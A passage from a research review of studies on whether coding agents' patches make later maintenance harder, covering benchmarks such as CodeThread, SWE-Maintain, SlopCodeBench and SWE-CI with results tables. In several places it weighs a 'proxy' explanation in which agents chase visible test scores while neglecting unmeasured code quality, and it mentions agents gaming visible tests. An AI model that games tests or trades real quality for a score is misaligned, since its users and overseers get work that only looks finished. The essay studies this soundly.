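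The other study examines a common complaint that agents write too much. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, took 7,660 passing patches from 18 models, undid each block of changes separately and reran the tests. If the tests still passed, they counted the block as unneeded. On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developers, but most of the extra edits were tests and documentation. About 11% of the blocks of code in an average agent patch were unneeded, slightly less than in the developers' patches. Under a stricter method that also compared how the code behaved, the agents' share was larger than the developers'. By either method, the newer agents' code is not obviously more padded than human code.

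Goel and colleagues also asked agents to audit their own changes. The agents found only 36% of the unneeded code, and about a third of the code they flagged was needed. This fits the capability explanation.

### From rejection to later cost

A rejected patch never enters the codebase, so it needs no maintenance, though it takes the time of the reviewer and of whoever revises it. Suppose that 40 of every 100 agent patches would be hard to maintain, compared with 20 of every 100 human ones, and that reviewers catch nine in ten of these. Four hard-to-maintain agent patches and two human ones would then enter the codebase. If nobody reviewed the agents' work, all 40 would. The maintenance work that agents create therefore depends at least as much on the review as on the agents.

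Projects often merge agents' code without human review. Amplifying, a site that tracks agents' pull requests, examined a July and August 2026 sample of 268 that significant projects had merged and found that 54.5% had no human reviewer. Merged code can also fail to achieve its purpose. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 merged agent fixes meant to make software faster, and nine brought no significant gain or made it slower. In *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), 3.68% of agents' merges later received a confirmed fix, compared with 2.34% of human merges.

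Even a careful reviewer can only predict how much work later changes will take, and no one has checked these predictions. The March study's sample would allow a rough check. Its reviewers rejected about 15 of 47 human patches that their projects had merged years before. If the rejected patches have needed more rework since then than the 32 accepted ones, that would suggest that a maintainer's rejection predicts later maintenance work, although a sample this small would reveal only a large difference.

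## Experiments that set the same later task on agent and human code

Researchers can set the same later task on agent-written code and on human code for the same job, then compare the results instead of relying on reviewers' predictions.

Suppose an agent attempts 100 later tasks on agent code and solves 50. The code may have caused the failures, or the tasks may have been hard. If the same agent solves 60 of the 100 tasks on human code, difficulty can't explain the gap, because the tasks are the same. The difference in success rates, here 10 percentage points, measures the effect of inheriting agent code instead of human code. Selection can't explain much of the gap either, since both versions come from the same project and serve the same request. Agents' results vary from run to run, so only averages over many tasks are informative.

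### Failing code and code that is harder to change

In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set out to separate two reasons a later task can go wrong. The inherited code may already fail tests of earlier work, or it may pass them all and still be harder to change. In the online shop, a refund function that leaves out the tax is an inherited test failure, because a test of a £20 refund would fail today. Three correct copies of the tax rule would pass that test and only make the code harder to change. Running the old tests would catch the missing tax, but removing the copies would require a better design.

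Tests don't always distinguish code that already contains a fault from code that is hard to change. Suppose that the original `refund_total` stopped with an error when an item had no price, while the agent's version treats the price as zero, and no test covers missing prices. The agent's version passes every test until someone adds one for this case. The later task then fails on the agent code and succeeds on the human code because of the existing fault, but the result wrongly suggests that the agent code was harder to change.

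### Rewriting functions and then fixing them

CodeThread is a method for turning existing benchmark tasks into comparisons of this kind. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) applied it to 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks, covering 78 repositories and ten programming languages. For each task, they deleted the bodies of certain functions and kept only their names and inputs. A language model described what the missing code should do, and an agent rewrote it from that description.

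The rewritten code had to pass every test that the original had passed and fail every test for the benchmark's own issue, so that the issue still needed resolving. An agent running the same model then tried to resolve that issue, once on the human version and once on the agent's version. About half of the tasks met both requirements for each of the two open models, and 406 met them for all four models. The table shows how many of these 406 each model solved, calculated from the percentages that Patel and colleagues report.

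| Model | Solved on human code | Solved on agent code | Change, points | Range across benchmarks, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 216 | 191 | −6.2 | −7.7 to +6.2 |
| GPT-5 | 187 | 187 | 0.0 | −12.5 to +3.1 |
| GLM 4.7 | 212 | 173 | −9.6 | −13.1 to −3.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 217 | 192 | −6.2 | −6.9 to 0.0 |

Across all four models, the success rate was 5.5 points lower on agent code. GLM had the largest drop, 13.1 points, on SWE-Bench Pro, which has 259 of the shared tasks. The most extreme gains and losses elsewhere are weak evidence. On FeatBench, a set of feature requests, Claude's gain of 6.2 points amounts to one task out of 16, and GPT-5's loss of 12.5 points amounts to two.

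The overall drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Across all the tasks that each model qualified for, an agent succeeded on only one of the two versions in 454 cases. It succeeded on the human version in 292 of these and on the agent version in 162, whereas the split should be about even if the code's origin made no difference. The 162 cases also suggest that luck played a large part in individual results, since Patel and colleagues ran each combination only once.

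### Complexity didn't predict the failures

Patel and colleagues then tested whether two measures of complexity and two of length, applied to the rewritten functions, predicted which version would succeed in these cases. They found no detectable relationship for any of the four.

Changes in how a function checks its inputs or handles errors predicted the outcome. A language model compared each pair of versions and labelled such changes, and a human audit confirmed its labels in 48 of 50 cases. When the agent's version contained such a change, the odds that only the human version led to success were 1.83 times as high (95% interval 1.15 to 2.92), enough to raise an even chance to about 65%. Agents also did worse on agent code when their second change was longer than the corresponding change on human code, but the extra length may be a result of the difficulty rather than its cause. All the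 factors together explained only a small part of the variation.

In one C program, the human version of a function reported failure to its caller. The agent's version checked the error message for certain words and, if it found them, printed the message and carried on. The agent kept this behaviour when it worked on the next issue, and the follow-up test failed. In another case, the original function rejected two lists as arguments, while the agent's version accepted them and built a result. The next task involved editing a different function, so the agent had no particular reason to look at this one, and a test that checked for the rejection failed.

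These are undetected faults more than awkward designs, and they account for only part of the gap. A judge model traced 54 of 262 failures (20.6%) to a difference in behaviour left over from the rewrite and judged 195 unrelated to any such difference. Patel and colleagues did not identify the causes of those 195.

*Do AI Agents Write Less Maintainable Code Than Human Developers?*, a conference abstract that describes the same design and the same four models, emphasizes complexity more. It reports that complexity and verbosity increase more when agents build on agent code than on human code. Both findings could be right, because agent code could be more complex on average without the extra complexity determining which tasks fail.

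CodeThread's design also limits what it can show about maintainability. The agent received the names of the functions and the files to edit, so its rewrites could differ in detail but hardly in structure. For example, it had little opportunity to scatter a tax rule over three places.

Some of the added checks may have come from the instructions. The published example of a description, for a function in the astronomy library Astropy, calls for an error if the function's two inputs are incompatible, but none of its implementation steps includes such a check. An agent that followed the description might add one that the human code lacked. The follow-up tests also came from developers who were working with the human version, so even a reasonable departure from its behaviour could count against the agent.

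The CodeThread result therefore fits the instruction explanation fairly well, in that the agents lacked context. Their requests were detailed, but they had never seen the deleted code and may not have known which errors other parts of the program relied on. However, the proxy explanation also predicts correct behaviour where the tests check it and divergence elsewhere. To distinguish the two explanations, a researcher could ask the agents to find out what callers expect before writing any code, and see whether the divergences disappear.

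### Agents that build on their own changes

Pan and colleagues used a design closer to ordinary maintenance. Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, contains 100 episodes from 50 Python repositories. Each episode consists of three real changes from a project's history, in their original order, such as a bug fix followed by two new features. The agent attempts the second and third tasks twice, once on code containing the developers' earlier changes and once on code containing its own. It starts every task in a fresh session, with no memory of its earlier work.

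The tasks are small. The median request is 24 words long, and the developers' median solution changes 17 lines in one file, not counting tests. Pan and colleagues replayed the developers' changes in order and kept an episode only if each task's tests still passed after the later changes, except for a few tests that those changes had deliberately made obsolete. So if an earlier test fails in the agent's version, the cause must be the agent's work and not a contradiction between the tasks.

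The experiment ran five coding systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, with each of two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash, producing 1,996 pairs of attempts at a later task. Agents' success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower on their own code than on the developers' (95% interval 4.1 to 7.2), and it was lower in all ten combinations of system and model. The gap grew from 4.0 points at the second task to 7.2 at the third.

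Both runs start the first task of each episode from identical code, so any difference in scores on that task must come from variation between runs. Agents scored 1.8 points higher on it in the runs that later used their own code, so that variation doesn't explain the later losses.

When Pan and colleagues required all the earlier tests to pass as well, the gap grew to 14.0 points. They then split the tasks by whether the agent's code failed earlier tests before the new task began.

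| Later tasks | Number | All tests pass, from developers' code | All tests pass, from own code | Difference, points (95% interval) | Difference on the new task alone, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −14.0 (−16.1 to −11.9) | −5.6 |
| Own code fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 (−24.5 to −19.3) | −7.6 |
| Own code passes earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 (−0.9 to +5.5) | −1.4 |
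| Passes, and next task not already solved | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% | +2.7 (−0.5 to +6.1) | −1.1 |

Two-thirds of the repositories that agents had modified already failed earlier tests. The 21.9-point drop in that group results partly from the standard used, because an agent that starts with a failing test can't meet that standard without fixing the earlier fault. The 7.6-point drop on the new task alone doesn't include this effect, and it shows that inherited faults also interfered with new work.

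Where the agent's code passed all the earlier tests, the disadvantage disappeared. Pan and colleagues also excluded a few next tasks that might already have been solved by accident, and some that they couldn't check. The estimate was then 2.7 points in favour of the agent's own code (95% interval −0.5 to +6.1). They conclude that agents leave behind failing tests much more than they leave behind code that is harder to change.

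That conclusion is slightly too strong. The interval rules out a disadvantage of more than half a point only on the stricter measure, which also requires the earlier tests to pass. On the new task alone, the estimate is −1.1 points, with an interval from −3.8 to +1.6, so a disadvantage of 3 points remains possible. The +2.7 estimate would also be too high if whatever favoured the agents' own runs by 1.8 points on the first task also favoured them later.

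### How one mistake spread in python_unidiff

One episode comes from python_unidiff, a Python library that reads diffs, the files that list the changes between two versions of a text. The first task was to add a helper called `from_string`, so that programmers could pass in a diff as a string instead of a file. The developers and the agent (Claude Code with DeepSeek V4 Flash) each did this in one line:

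```python
return cls(StringIO(data))      # the developers
return cls(diff.splitlines())   # the agent
```

`StringIO` makes a string behave like an open file. If the string contains two lines, reading it line by line gives `"a\n"` and `"b\n"`, where `\n` marks the end of a line. By default, `splitlines` removes those markers and gives `"a"` and `"b"`. The agent's version failed the tests that were hidden from the agent.

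The second task was to let the library's main constructor accept strings too. The agent used `StringIO` and passed when it started from the developers' code. When it started from its own code, it read the helper, reused `splitlines` in the constructor and failed. This left the same mistake in two places, both of which a maintainer would have to find and fix.

Maintainers usually want existing approaches to be reused. The agent could evidently write the correct version, since it did so when the surrounding code suggested it. But a habit of trusting whatever is in the file looks more like poor judgement than neglect of something unmeasured, because noticing the dropped line endings would have improved the agent's score.

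In another of Pan and colleagues' examples, the agent had to port parse_crontab, a library for reading schedules, from Python 2 to Python 3. The developers defined the names missing from Python 3 once for the whole file, while the agent rewrote only the lines that the task exercised. The agent's version did pass the tests for that task and the next. Later commits from the project's history added code that used the missing names, and 8 of 10 tests for the third task failed. This failure is much closer to the usual meaning of technical debt. The comparison is slightly unfair to the agent, though, because the developers wrote the later code for a file in which those names existed. If they had been working with the agent's version, they would probably have noticed the problem as soon as they ran the new code.

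### Failing an earlier test is a checkable failure

The proxy explanation concerns qualities that nobody checks, but agents in SWE-Maintain mainly did badly on something a program can check. Success rates on the first task of an episode ranged from 11% to 53% across the systems and models. Most of the inherited failures are therefore what one would expect from agents that hadn't completed the earlier task. Because those agents also scored poorly, the failures are weak evidence that they had sacrificed maintainability for a good score.

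Pan and colleagues' breakdown of the failures suggests the same conclusion. In 28% of failures, the agent produced no valid change for the preceding task. In 38%, the code ran but gave wrong results. In another 26%, the tests used a name or a set of inputs that the agent's code didn't have. Reviewers had checked that every test followed from the request, but Pan and colleagues acknowledge that some tests depend on the developers' choice of interface, a problem that Ding also found in another benchmark. The capability explanation accounts for many of these failures, and the instruction explanation accounts for some of the rest.

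Agents almost never repaired the failures they inherited, but nobody had asked them to, and they couldn't see the failing tests or remember the earlier task. A programmer who joined a project in the same circumstances would probably miss many of these failures too.

The proxy explanation is still possible even though the tests were hidden. An agent could leave this kind of fault by writing one quick test of its own, seeing it pass and stopping, and its habit of stopping there might come from training. SWE-Maintain can't distinguish that from an honest mistake. Letting some agents run the earlier tests would help, because an honest mistake would be a less likely explanation if they still left those tests failing.

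The experiment also carried every change forward, however bad. A real project that ran adequate tests would reject many of these changes before anyone built on them. But in 192 of the 300 tasks, the hidden tests came from the developers' own change, so a project that had an agent make the change might not have had those tests.

### Why the two studies disagree about code that passes

All the agent code in CodeThread had passed its earlier tests, but agents still did about 5.5 points worse on the later task when they started from it than when they started from human code. In SWE-Maintain, agents did no worse with agent code that had passed its earlier tests. Several differences between the studies could explain the conflicting results, and nobody has yet tested which matter most.

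Undetected faults were more likely to affect later work in CodeThread than in SWE-Maintain. CodeThread's follow-up issue was meant to depend on the functions that the agent had just rewritten, so a small difference in behaviour could easily affect the result. A fault in one file often does no harm to a task in another, and in SWE-Maintain only 122 of the 200 later tasks changed a file that an earlier developer's patch had changed. Of the 200, 55 were independent of the earlier tasks.

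"Passing" also means different things in SWE-Maintain and CodeThread. In SWE-Maintain, the agent never saw the tests that its earlier work had to pass. In CodeThread, the rewritten code had to pass tests that the original program already passed, and many of these were probably in the repository for the agent to run. The SpecBench results showed that code can pass visible tests and still fail hidden ones, so the passing code in SWE-Maintain may have met a higher standard.

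CodeThread's filter may have biased the results against the agents. The human version of each program contains the bug, or lacks the feature, that the follow-up issue describes. If an agent's rewrite already fixed part of the bug or added part of the feature, the filter removed that rewrite, even though it would have helped whoever worked on the code next. Patel and colleagues say the filter kept a large majority of cases and that such early solutions were often accidental, so the effect may be small.

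The group without a disadvantage in SWE-Maintain is not a random sample either, because it contains the tasks that followed successful work, which were easier. Agents starting from the developers' code met the stricter standard on 54.3% of these tasks, compared with 23.7% of the others. If agents write their most awkward code when a job is difficult, most of that code will be in the group that already fails tests, where the effects of awkwardness can't be separated from the effects of faults.

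The two studies also used different models. CodeThread used models from 2025 and early 2026, and its results ranged from no overall change for GPT-5 to a drop of 9.6 points for GLM. If CodeThread had used only GPT-5, its result would have matched SWE-Maintain's. Running CodeThread's four models on SWE-Maintain's episodes would show how much of the disagreement comes from the models.

In both studies, though, standard measures of code quality were poor predictors of trouble. Pan and colleagues compared six properties of agents' earlier changes, including size, complexity and the number of other parts affected. None predicted when an agent would fail on its own code after succeeding on the developers' code, but with only 36 such failures, a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed.

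### Extra effort on messier code

Success rates can also miss the extra work that technical debt causes. If code contains three copies of a tax rule, an agent may update all of them and pass the tests, but this takes more searching and editing than updating a single copy.

Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, measured this kind of effort. They made two versions of each of six programs, with the same behaviour but different numbers of warnings from SonarQube, a static analysis tool. For three programs they had agents make clean code messier, for example by duplicating logic and adding unused code. For the other three they had agents clean up messy code. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, then attempted 33 tasks ten times on each version. The researchers work for SonarSource, which makes SonarQube and has an interest in showing that clean code is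 worth having.

The agents passed about the same share of tests on the cleaner code (91.3%) as on the messier code (92.1%). On the cleaner code they read 7% fewer tokens, wrote 8.5% fewer, and returned 34% less often to files they had already edited. These reductions were largest on tasks that involved several parts of a program. But on tasks concentrated in one very complicated function, cleaning up the code did not reduce token use, because it had spread the same logic over more places to read.

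Results varied a lot around these averages. Agents used more input tokens on the cleaner version in 11 of 27 tasks, not counting six that were meant to be unaffected. The study also compared clean code with messy code rather than human code with agent code, so it doesn't show that agents write messier code than people. But it does show that an agent can inherit code with thousands of extra warnings and succeed just as often, which is a reason not to treat equal success rates as evidence that there is no technical debt.

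Pan and colleagues also measured effort by counting tokens. On the 325 later tasks that agents solved from both starting points, with all earlier tests still passing, they typically used about 3% more tokens on agent code than on human code, with an interval from 3% fewer to 8% more. OpenHands was an exception, using 19% more. For changes as small as those in SWE-Maintain, agents' code doesn't seem to take other agents much more effort to change, provided that it works.

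### People as the later maintainers

In all these studies, an agent did the later maintenance. An agent can search a whole repository in seconds and read repetitive code without tiring, so its difficulties may not match a person's.

The main experiment with people predates coding agents. For *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) recruited 151 participants, nearly all professional developers, in late 2024 and January 2025. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a small Java web application, some with an AI assistant and others without. In the second, 75 new participants were each randomly assigned one of these solutions to extend without AI. Borg and colleagues passed on only solutions that met the acceptance tests, so inherited test failures did not affect the result.

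Participants took a median of 136 minutes to extend the AI-assisted code and 173 minutes to extend code written without AI. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.56), with a 95% interval from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower for the AI-assisted code. On an automatic quality scale from 1 to 10, the finished programs scored 8.49 in the AI-assisted group and 8.44 in the other. People who extended AI-assisted code made a complicated method worse more often (55% versus 31%), but they also removed such methods more often.

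The experiment was too small to rule out a meaningful effect. Borg and colleagues planned for 128 people in the second phase but had 75, which gave them only a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference. About half of all participants took breaks, and many of them had to estimate their own times.

This result is dated by the standards of late 2026. Most of the assistants completed lines of code or answered questions in a chat, and no participant handed the entire task to an autonomous agent. A person decided what to keep, so the code reflected that person's judgement as well as the assistant's output. The experiment found no sign of a serious problem with code written this way, so there is no difference for the four explanations to account for. It provides very little evidence about patches that an agent writes from a short request and nobody edits.

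A newer experiment, *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), suggests that using an agent can make later work harder for reasons that may lie outside the code. In it, 54 computer science students built a small web game. Some used an agent that edited their files. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both groups then answered questions about their own programs and had 20 minutes to add features without the agent.

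The students with the agent built better games at first, but their understanding of them was more than 0.8 standard deviations lower. They did only slightly better at adding features, and they did worse once Balepur and colleagues accounted for how good each student's game was at the start. Students who understood their code better tended to extend it more successfully.

The students didn't swap programs, so the experiment can't separate the quality of the code from the students' knowledge of it. The agent also ran GPT-4.1, an old model by then. Even perfectly organised code would take longer to change if the person responsible for it had never had to think it through. That extra time would be a real maintenance cost, and it would come from how people and agents had divided the work, whether or not the agent was pursuing a proxy.

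## Experiments in which agents extend code over many steps

In the python_unidiff episode, an agent copied its own mistake from one task into the next. But each of Pan and colleagues' episodes had only three tasks, too few to show whether such damage keeps building up. Other researchers have had agents work on the same program for longer. The agents' work often deteriorated in two of these experiments, while almost nothing broke in a third.

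### Building a program in instalments

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) contains 36 programming problems, each divided into three to eight steps called checkpoints, for a total of 196 checkpoints. The agent writes a program from scratch at the first checkpoint and extends its own code at each later one. It starts each checkpoint in a new session, with only the new request and the files from earlier checkpoints.

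In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches source code. At first the tool only has to find text in Python files. Later requests add JavaScript and C++, then searches based on the structure of the code, then automatic fixes, and finally three more languages. An agent that hard-coded Python handling into its search function would have to rework that function at the second step and again at the fifth. The requests describe only the program's external behavior, so the agent makes all the design decisions. It never sees the tests or their results.

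None of the 15 models solved any problem from start to finish. A step counts as solved only if the program passes every test, including those from earlier steps, so one early mistake can make every later step fail. GPT-5.5 did best, solving 29 of the 196 steps (14.8%). It solved 28.1% when Orlanski and colleagues ignored the earlier steps' tests, and 66.8% when they counted only tests of behaviour that the request had stated or shown. Agents usually implemented the main features but failed on details.

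### Structural erosion and verbosity

Structural erosion measures how much of a program's complexity is concentrated in its most complicated functions. Each function gets a weight:

weight = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of the total weight that belongs to functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has these four functions:

| Function | Complexity | Lines | Weight |
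|---|---|---|---|
| `run_search` | 20 | 100 | 200 |
| `read_rules` | 5 | 25 | 25 |
| `find_files` | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| `print_match` | 3 | 9 | 9 |

Only `run_search` is above the threshold, so erosion is 200 ÷ 250 = 0.8. If the agent split it into three functions with complexities of 7 or 8, erosion would fall to zero, even if a reader then had to jump between them to follow the same logic.

Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as a variable that the program uses only once. A line that does both counts once. If 30 of 100 lines match a pattern and 20 are duplicates, including 10 that also match a pattern, verbosity is 0.4.

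As agents worked through a problem, erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. Between the first step and the last, the average number of highly complex functions per program grew from 3.6 to 23.7. Duplication nearly doubled, while wasteful patterns became barely more common. Most of the growth in verbosity was therefore duplicated code, like the online shop's copied tax rule.

While extending a program that manages computing resources, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded the main function from 38 lines to 240 over eight steps. The function first used Python's standard tool for reading command-line options. By the end, the agent had replaced that tool with its own loop, which had separate branches for options written like `--role admin` and `--role=admin`. It repeated this pair of branches for each of seven options instead of moving the shared logic into a helper function. A maintainer might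 have to edit 14 branches to change how the program reads options.

### The comparison with 473 human projects

Orlanski and colleagues computed the same scores for 473 Python repositories, from hobby projects to major frameworks, sampling up to 30 commits from each project's history.

| | Human repositories | Agents' programs |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Average verbosity | 0.19 | 0.44 |
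| Share in which erosion rose | 53% | 77% |
| Share in which verbosity rose | 68% | 75.5% |
| Typical rise in erosion per sample or step | 0.005 | 0.026 |
| Typical rise in verbosity per sample or step | 0.002 | 0.014 |

Human code also gets worse by these measures, and verbosity rose almost as often in human projects as in agents' programs. The main difference is that agents' code scores worse and deteriorates faster. The gap hardly depends on the human projects' popularity, since average erosion was 0.33 in those with under 100 GitHub stars and 0.37 in those with at least 10,000. But the agents wrote new programs from scratch in at most eight steps, while the human projects were existing repositories that people maintained. Each step in SlopCodeBench also adds a whole feature to a program that barely existed a few steps earlier, so the program's scores can change quickly. The selection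 explanation could therefore account for part of the gap. A fair comparison would have people write the same 36 programs from the same requests.

A high verbosity score can also reflect how a project organises its code. Hugging Face's transformers library scores 0.45, about the same as the average agent program, because it keeps a separate implementation for each family of models.

### Erosion hardly predicts trouble at the next step

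Erosion barely predicted the next step's pass rate (correlation −0.018), though agents should do worse after a badly eroded step if erosion makes code harder to change. Its correlation with the next step's cost was 0.167, which accounts for less than 3% of the variation. The number of lines in the program was more strongly correlated with both pass rate (−0.212) and cost (0.502).

The average cost of a step more than doubled between the start and the end of a problem. Technical debt could explain some of that increase, but the agent also has more code to read by then, and the later requests may be harder. Patel and colleagues likewise found that complexity didn't predict which later tasks failed. The rise in erosion is good evidence that agents' code becomes less tidy as they extend it, but only weak evidence that this makes later changes more expensive, at least for other agents.

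### Newer models write less padding but still concentrate complexity

The SlopCodeBench paper covers models up to GPT-5.5. Snorkel AI, which helps fund the benchmark, runs a leaderboard called *SlopCode Bench* that covered several newer models by 21 November 2026. Correctness has improved slowly, and the best result is from GPT-6 Astra, which solved 16.3% of steps. Verbosity has fallen a good deal. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.16 at its higher effort setting, slightly below the human average, but the comparison is rough because the leaderboard now describes 205 rules instead of 137. Erosion has not fallen in the same way. The models newer than GPT-5.5 scored between 0.47 and 0.79, all well above the human average of 0.34. The leaderboard gives only average levels, so it doesn't show whether newer models' code gets worse more slowly.

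It does show what happens when the same model spends more effort:

| Model | Effort | Erosion | Steps solved | Cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Medium | 0.70 | 14.3% | $0.99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Extra high | 0.50 | 12.8% | $4.17 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Medium | 0.70 | 14.8% | $1.33 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Extra high | 0.56 | 16.3% | $3.87 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Medium | 0.79 | 15.3% | $1.25 |
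| GPT-6 Sol | Extra high | 0.75 | 13.3% | $2.64 |

With more effort, Opus 5.5 wrote code that was much less eroded, but it solved slightly fewer steps. It evidently could write better-structured code but didn't at the medium setting. This resembles the choice between patches A and B. The pattern is much weaker for GPT-6 Sol, and each row is a single run.

### Prompts that ask for cleaner code

The standard prompt in SlopCodeBench tells the agent to write a program that fully meets the specification, and adds, "That is all you need to do." An agent that followed this literally would have no reason to spend effort on structure. Orlanski and colleagues therefore tried two other prompts on three models. The "anti-slop" prompt listed things to avoid, including overgrown functions, heavy nesting, needless checks and long if-else chains. The "plan-first" prompt told the agent to plan, write a simple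 solution, check it and then refactor (reorganise the code without changing what it does). The agents received these instructions at every step.

| Model | Prompt | Erosion | Verbosity | Steps solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Standard | 0.64 | 0.46 | 11.2% |
| | Anti-slop | 0.42 | 0.31 | 11.2% |
| | Plan-first | 0.55 | 0.40 | 8.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Standard | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.7% |
| | Anti-slop | 0.28 | 0.24 | 9.2% |
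| | Plan-first | 0.39 | 0.30 | 9.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | Standard | 0.49 | 0.32 | 14.8% |
| | Anti-slop | 0.21 | 0.21 | 9.2% |
| | Plan-first | 0.29 | 0.25 | 8.2% |

Both prompts improved the code from the first step. With the anti-slop prompt, GPT-5.5's average erosion was below that of the human projects. But the code still got worse at about the same rate as without the prompts. Only GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt produced code that improved between the first step and the last. The two prompts raised the cost of a step by 12.1% on average, and mostly lowered the share of steps solved. GPT-5.5 went from 29 solved steps to 18 with the anti-slop prompt, but some of that drop may be chance, because there was only one run per prompt and early mistakes spoiled later steps.

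The lower starting level supports the instruction explanation. The models wrote much tidier code when asked, so a lack of skill can't explain why they hadn't done so under the standard prompt. However, the anti-slop prompt named almost exactly what the two scores count. The proxy explanation predicts that a request for quality will improve the visible signs of quality more than the underlying design, and these results don't rule that out. Later steps did not become easier to solve, which they should have if the design had improved.

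The continuing decline is harder to explain by missing instructions. From the second step on, the anti-slop prompt told agents to focus only on adding the new features, which could have discouraged them from reorganising older code. But the decline also continued under the plan-first prompt, which had no such line and asked for refactoring every time. These models may be unable to reorganise a growing program, or they may be able to but tend not to.

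### Decline when no test is in view

In Microsoft's table experiment, agents could see their test results improve while they neglected the library. The agents in SlopCodeBench saw no test results, so gaming visible tests can't explain why their code got worse. The remaining explanations are a habit from training or a limit of ability, though the instructions may also have contributed.

The habit might be to add another branch to a function that already does something similar, which is often the quickest way to add a feature. Training on single bug fixes could have encouraged such edits, and the model might keep making them when nobody is scoring its work. This would still fit the proxy explanation.

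Limited ability, without any misalignment, would produce much the same curve. The agent has no memory of earlier sessions, so it can't detect that a function has grown at every step. Nobody tells it what the next request will be or, at the first step, that there will be one. Quick code is sensible for a program that nobody will extend, so poor structure at the first step isn't necessarily a mistake.

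Running SlopCodeBench on saved versions of one model from before and after reinforcement learning would help to show whether a habit or limited capability causes the decline in code quality. If training made the model more capable but the quality of its code declined faster, a habit would be the better explanation.

### SWE-CI and eight months of project history

Chen and colleagues' SWE-CI starts agents in a real project, whereas SlopCodeBench starts them in an empty folder. Each of SWE-CI's 100 tasks consists of two versions of a Python project, on average 233 days and 71 commits apart, and the agents must make the older version behave like the newer one. In each round, one agent, the architect, reads the tests that still fail and writes up to five requirements. A second agent, the programmer, implements them, and the system runs the tests again. This repeats for up to 20 rounds.

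The benchmark's main measure, EvoScore, starts from the number of tests that pass after each round. Let n₀ be the number that pass at the start, n\* the number that pass in the target version, and n the number that pass now. The progress made is

a = (n − n₀) / (n\* − n₀)

so 0 means no progress and 1 means that the agents have closed the whole gap. If n falls below n₀, the formula becomes (n − n₀) / n₀, which reaches −1 when the agents have broken everything that used to work. EvoScore is a weighted average of a over all the rounds:

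EvoScore = Σ γⁱ aᵢ / Σ γⁱ

With γ above 1, later rounds count for more. Suppose 80 tests pass at the start and 100 in the target version. Over three rounds, one pair of agents passes 96, 92 and then 88 tests, and another passes 88, 92 and then 96. Both pairs score 0.6 when γ is 1, but when γ is 2, the first scores 0.51 and the second 0.69.

EvoScore is based on the idea that agents that write poor code early will struggle later. But agents that meet every requirement in the first round get a perfect score however messy their code is, so EvoScore reflects general ability at least as much as maintainability. The experiment also lacks a run that starts the later rounds from human code, which Pan and colleagues' experiment had. Newer models always scored higher than older ones from the same company, and the gains were largest for models released in 2026.

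The results for regressions look much worse. Chen and colleagues computed a zero-regression rate, the share of tasks in which no test that had passed failed in a later round. In the April 2026 version of their paper, most of the 20 models scored below 0.25, and only two Claude Opus models scored above 0.5. This standard is demanding over many rounds. If each round independently had a 7% chance of causing a regression, only 23% of 20-round tasks would end without one.

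The agents' instructions also forbade them to run any tests. A programmer on a real project would normally run the existing tests before handing over a change, and would catch many regressions that way. The low rates therefore reflect how often agents break code when they edit it without testing, not how often they would break it in normal use.

The instructions may also explain an earlier result, in which all 20 models' code had a worse Maintainability Index than the human solutions and their patches were shorter. The prompt told the programmer to make only necessary changes and not to expand the scope, so an agent that left the structure alone was following instructions. Chen and colleagues instead suggest that models make the smallest change that meets the immediate need, while people invest in structure. The result fits the instruction explanation at least as well as the proxy explanation.

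### A December 2026 study with almost no regressions

In *Everything but the Software* (2026), Microsoft engineers Servera Bondroit and Cabezas Martin report an experiment testing whether code deteriorates as agents add features to it. Earlier, one of them had put a team of agents to work on an application. After five days the agents had completed 47 issues and the checks were passing, but he could not sign in. That failure came largely from missing configuration, but it prompted the experiment.

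Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.1 Sol each built a small Python package for managing cases, one feature at a time. After ten features, each agent received a change request it had not known about. In some runs, the agent only worked on features, in either normal or longer sessions. In others, it had a second session after each feature to clean up the code, review it without editing, or repair departures from the earlier specifications. Each model did 21 runs of each of the five kinds, for a total of 315.

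Only one of the 315 runs had an open regression at the end of the ten features, meaning that something that had worked earlier was broken. In that run, a rule about residents' consent stopped working at the seventh feature and stayed broken. Sonnet and Gemini passed more than 99% of the 127 hidden tests on average. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged between 92% and 95%, mainly because many of its runs never delivered the ninth feature.

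The clean-up sessions improved the code's structure as intended. They left no function with a complexity above 10 in any run and cut Sonnet's style warnings from 28 per thousand lines to about 2. The next table compares runs with only normal feature sessions ("without") to runs with clean-up after every feature ("with").

| | Sonnet 5.5, without / with | Gemini 4 Argon, without / with | GPT-6.1 Sol, without / with |
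|---|---|---|---|
| Functions above complexity 10 | 1.1% / 0% | 0.3% / 0% | 3.4% / 0% |
| Cost of the ten features, credits | 55 / 115 | 113 / 253 | 156 / 287 |
| Change request completed, of 21 runs | 21 / 21 | 6 / 8 | 19 / 17 or 18 |
| Cost of the change request, credits | 11.1 / 12.1 | 27.1 / 30.8 | 39.3 / 38.5 |

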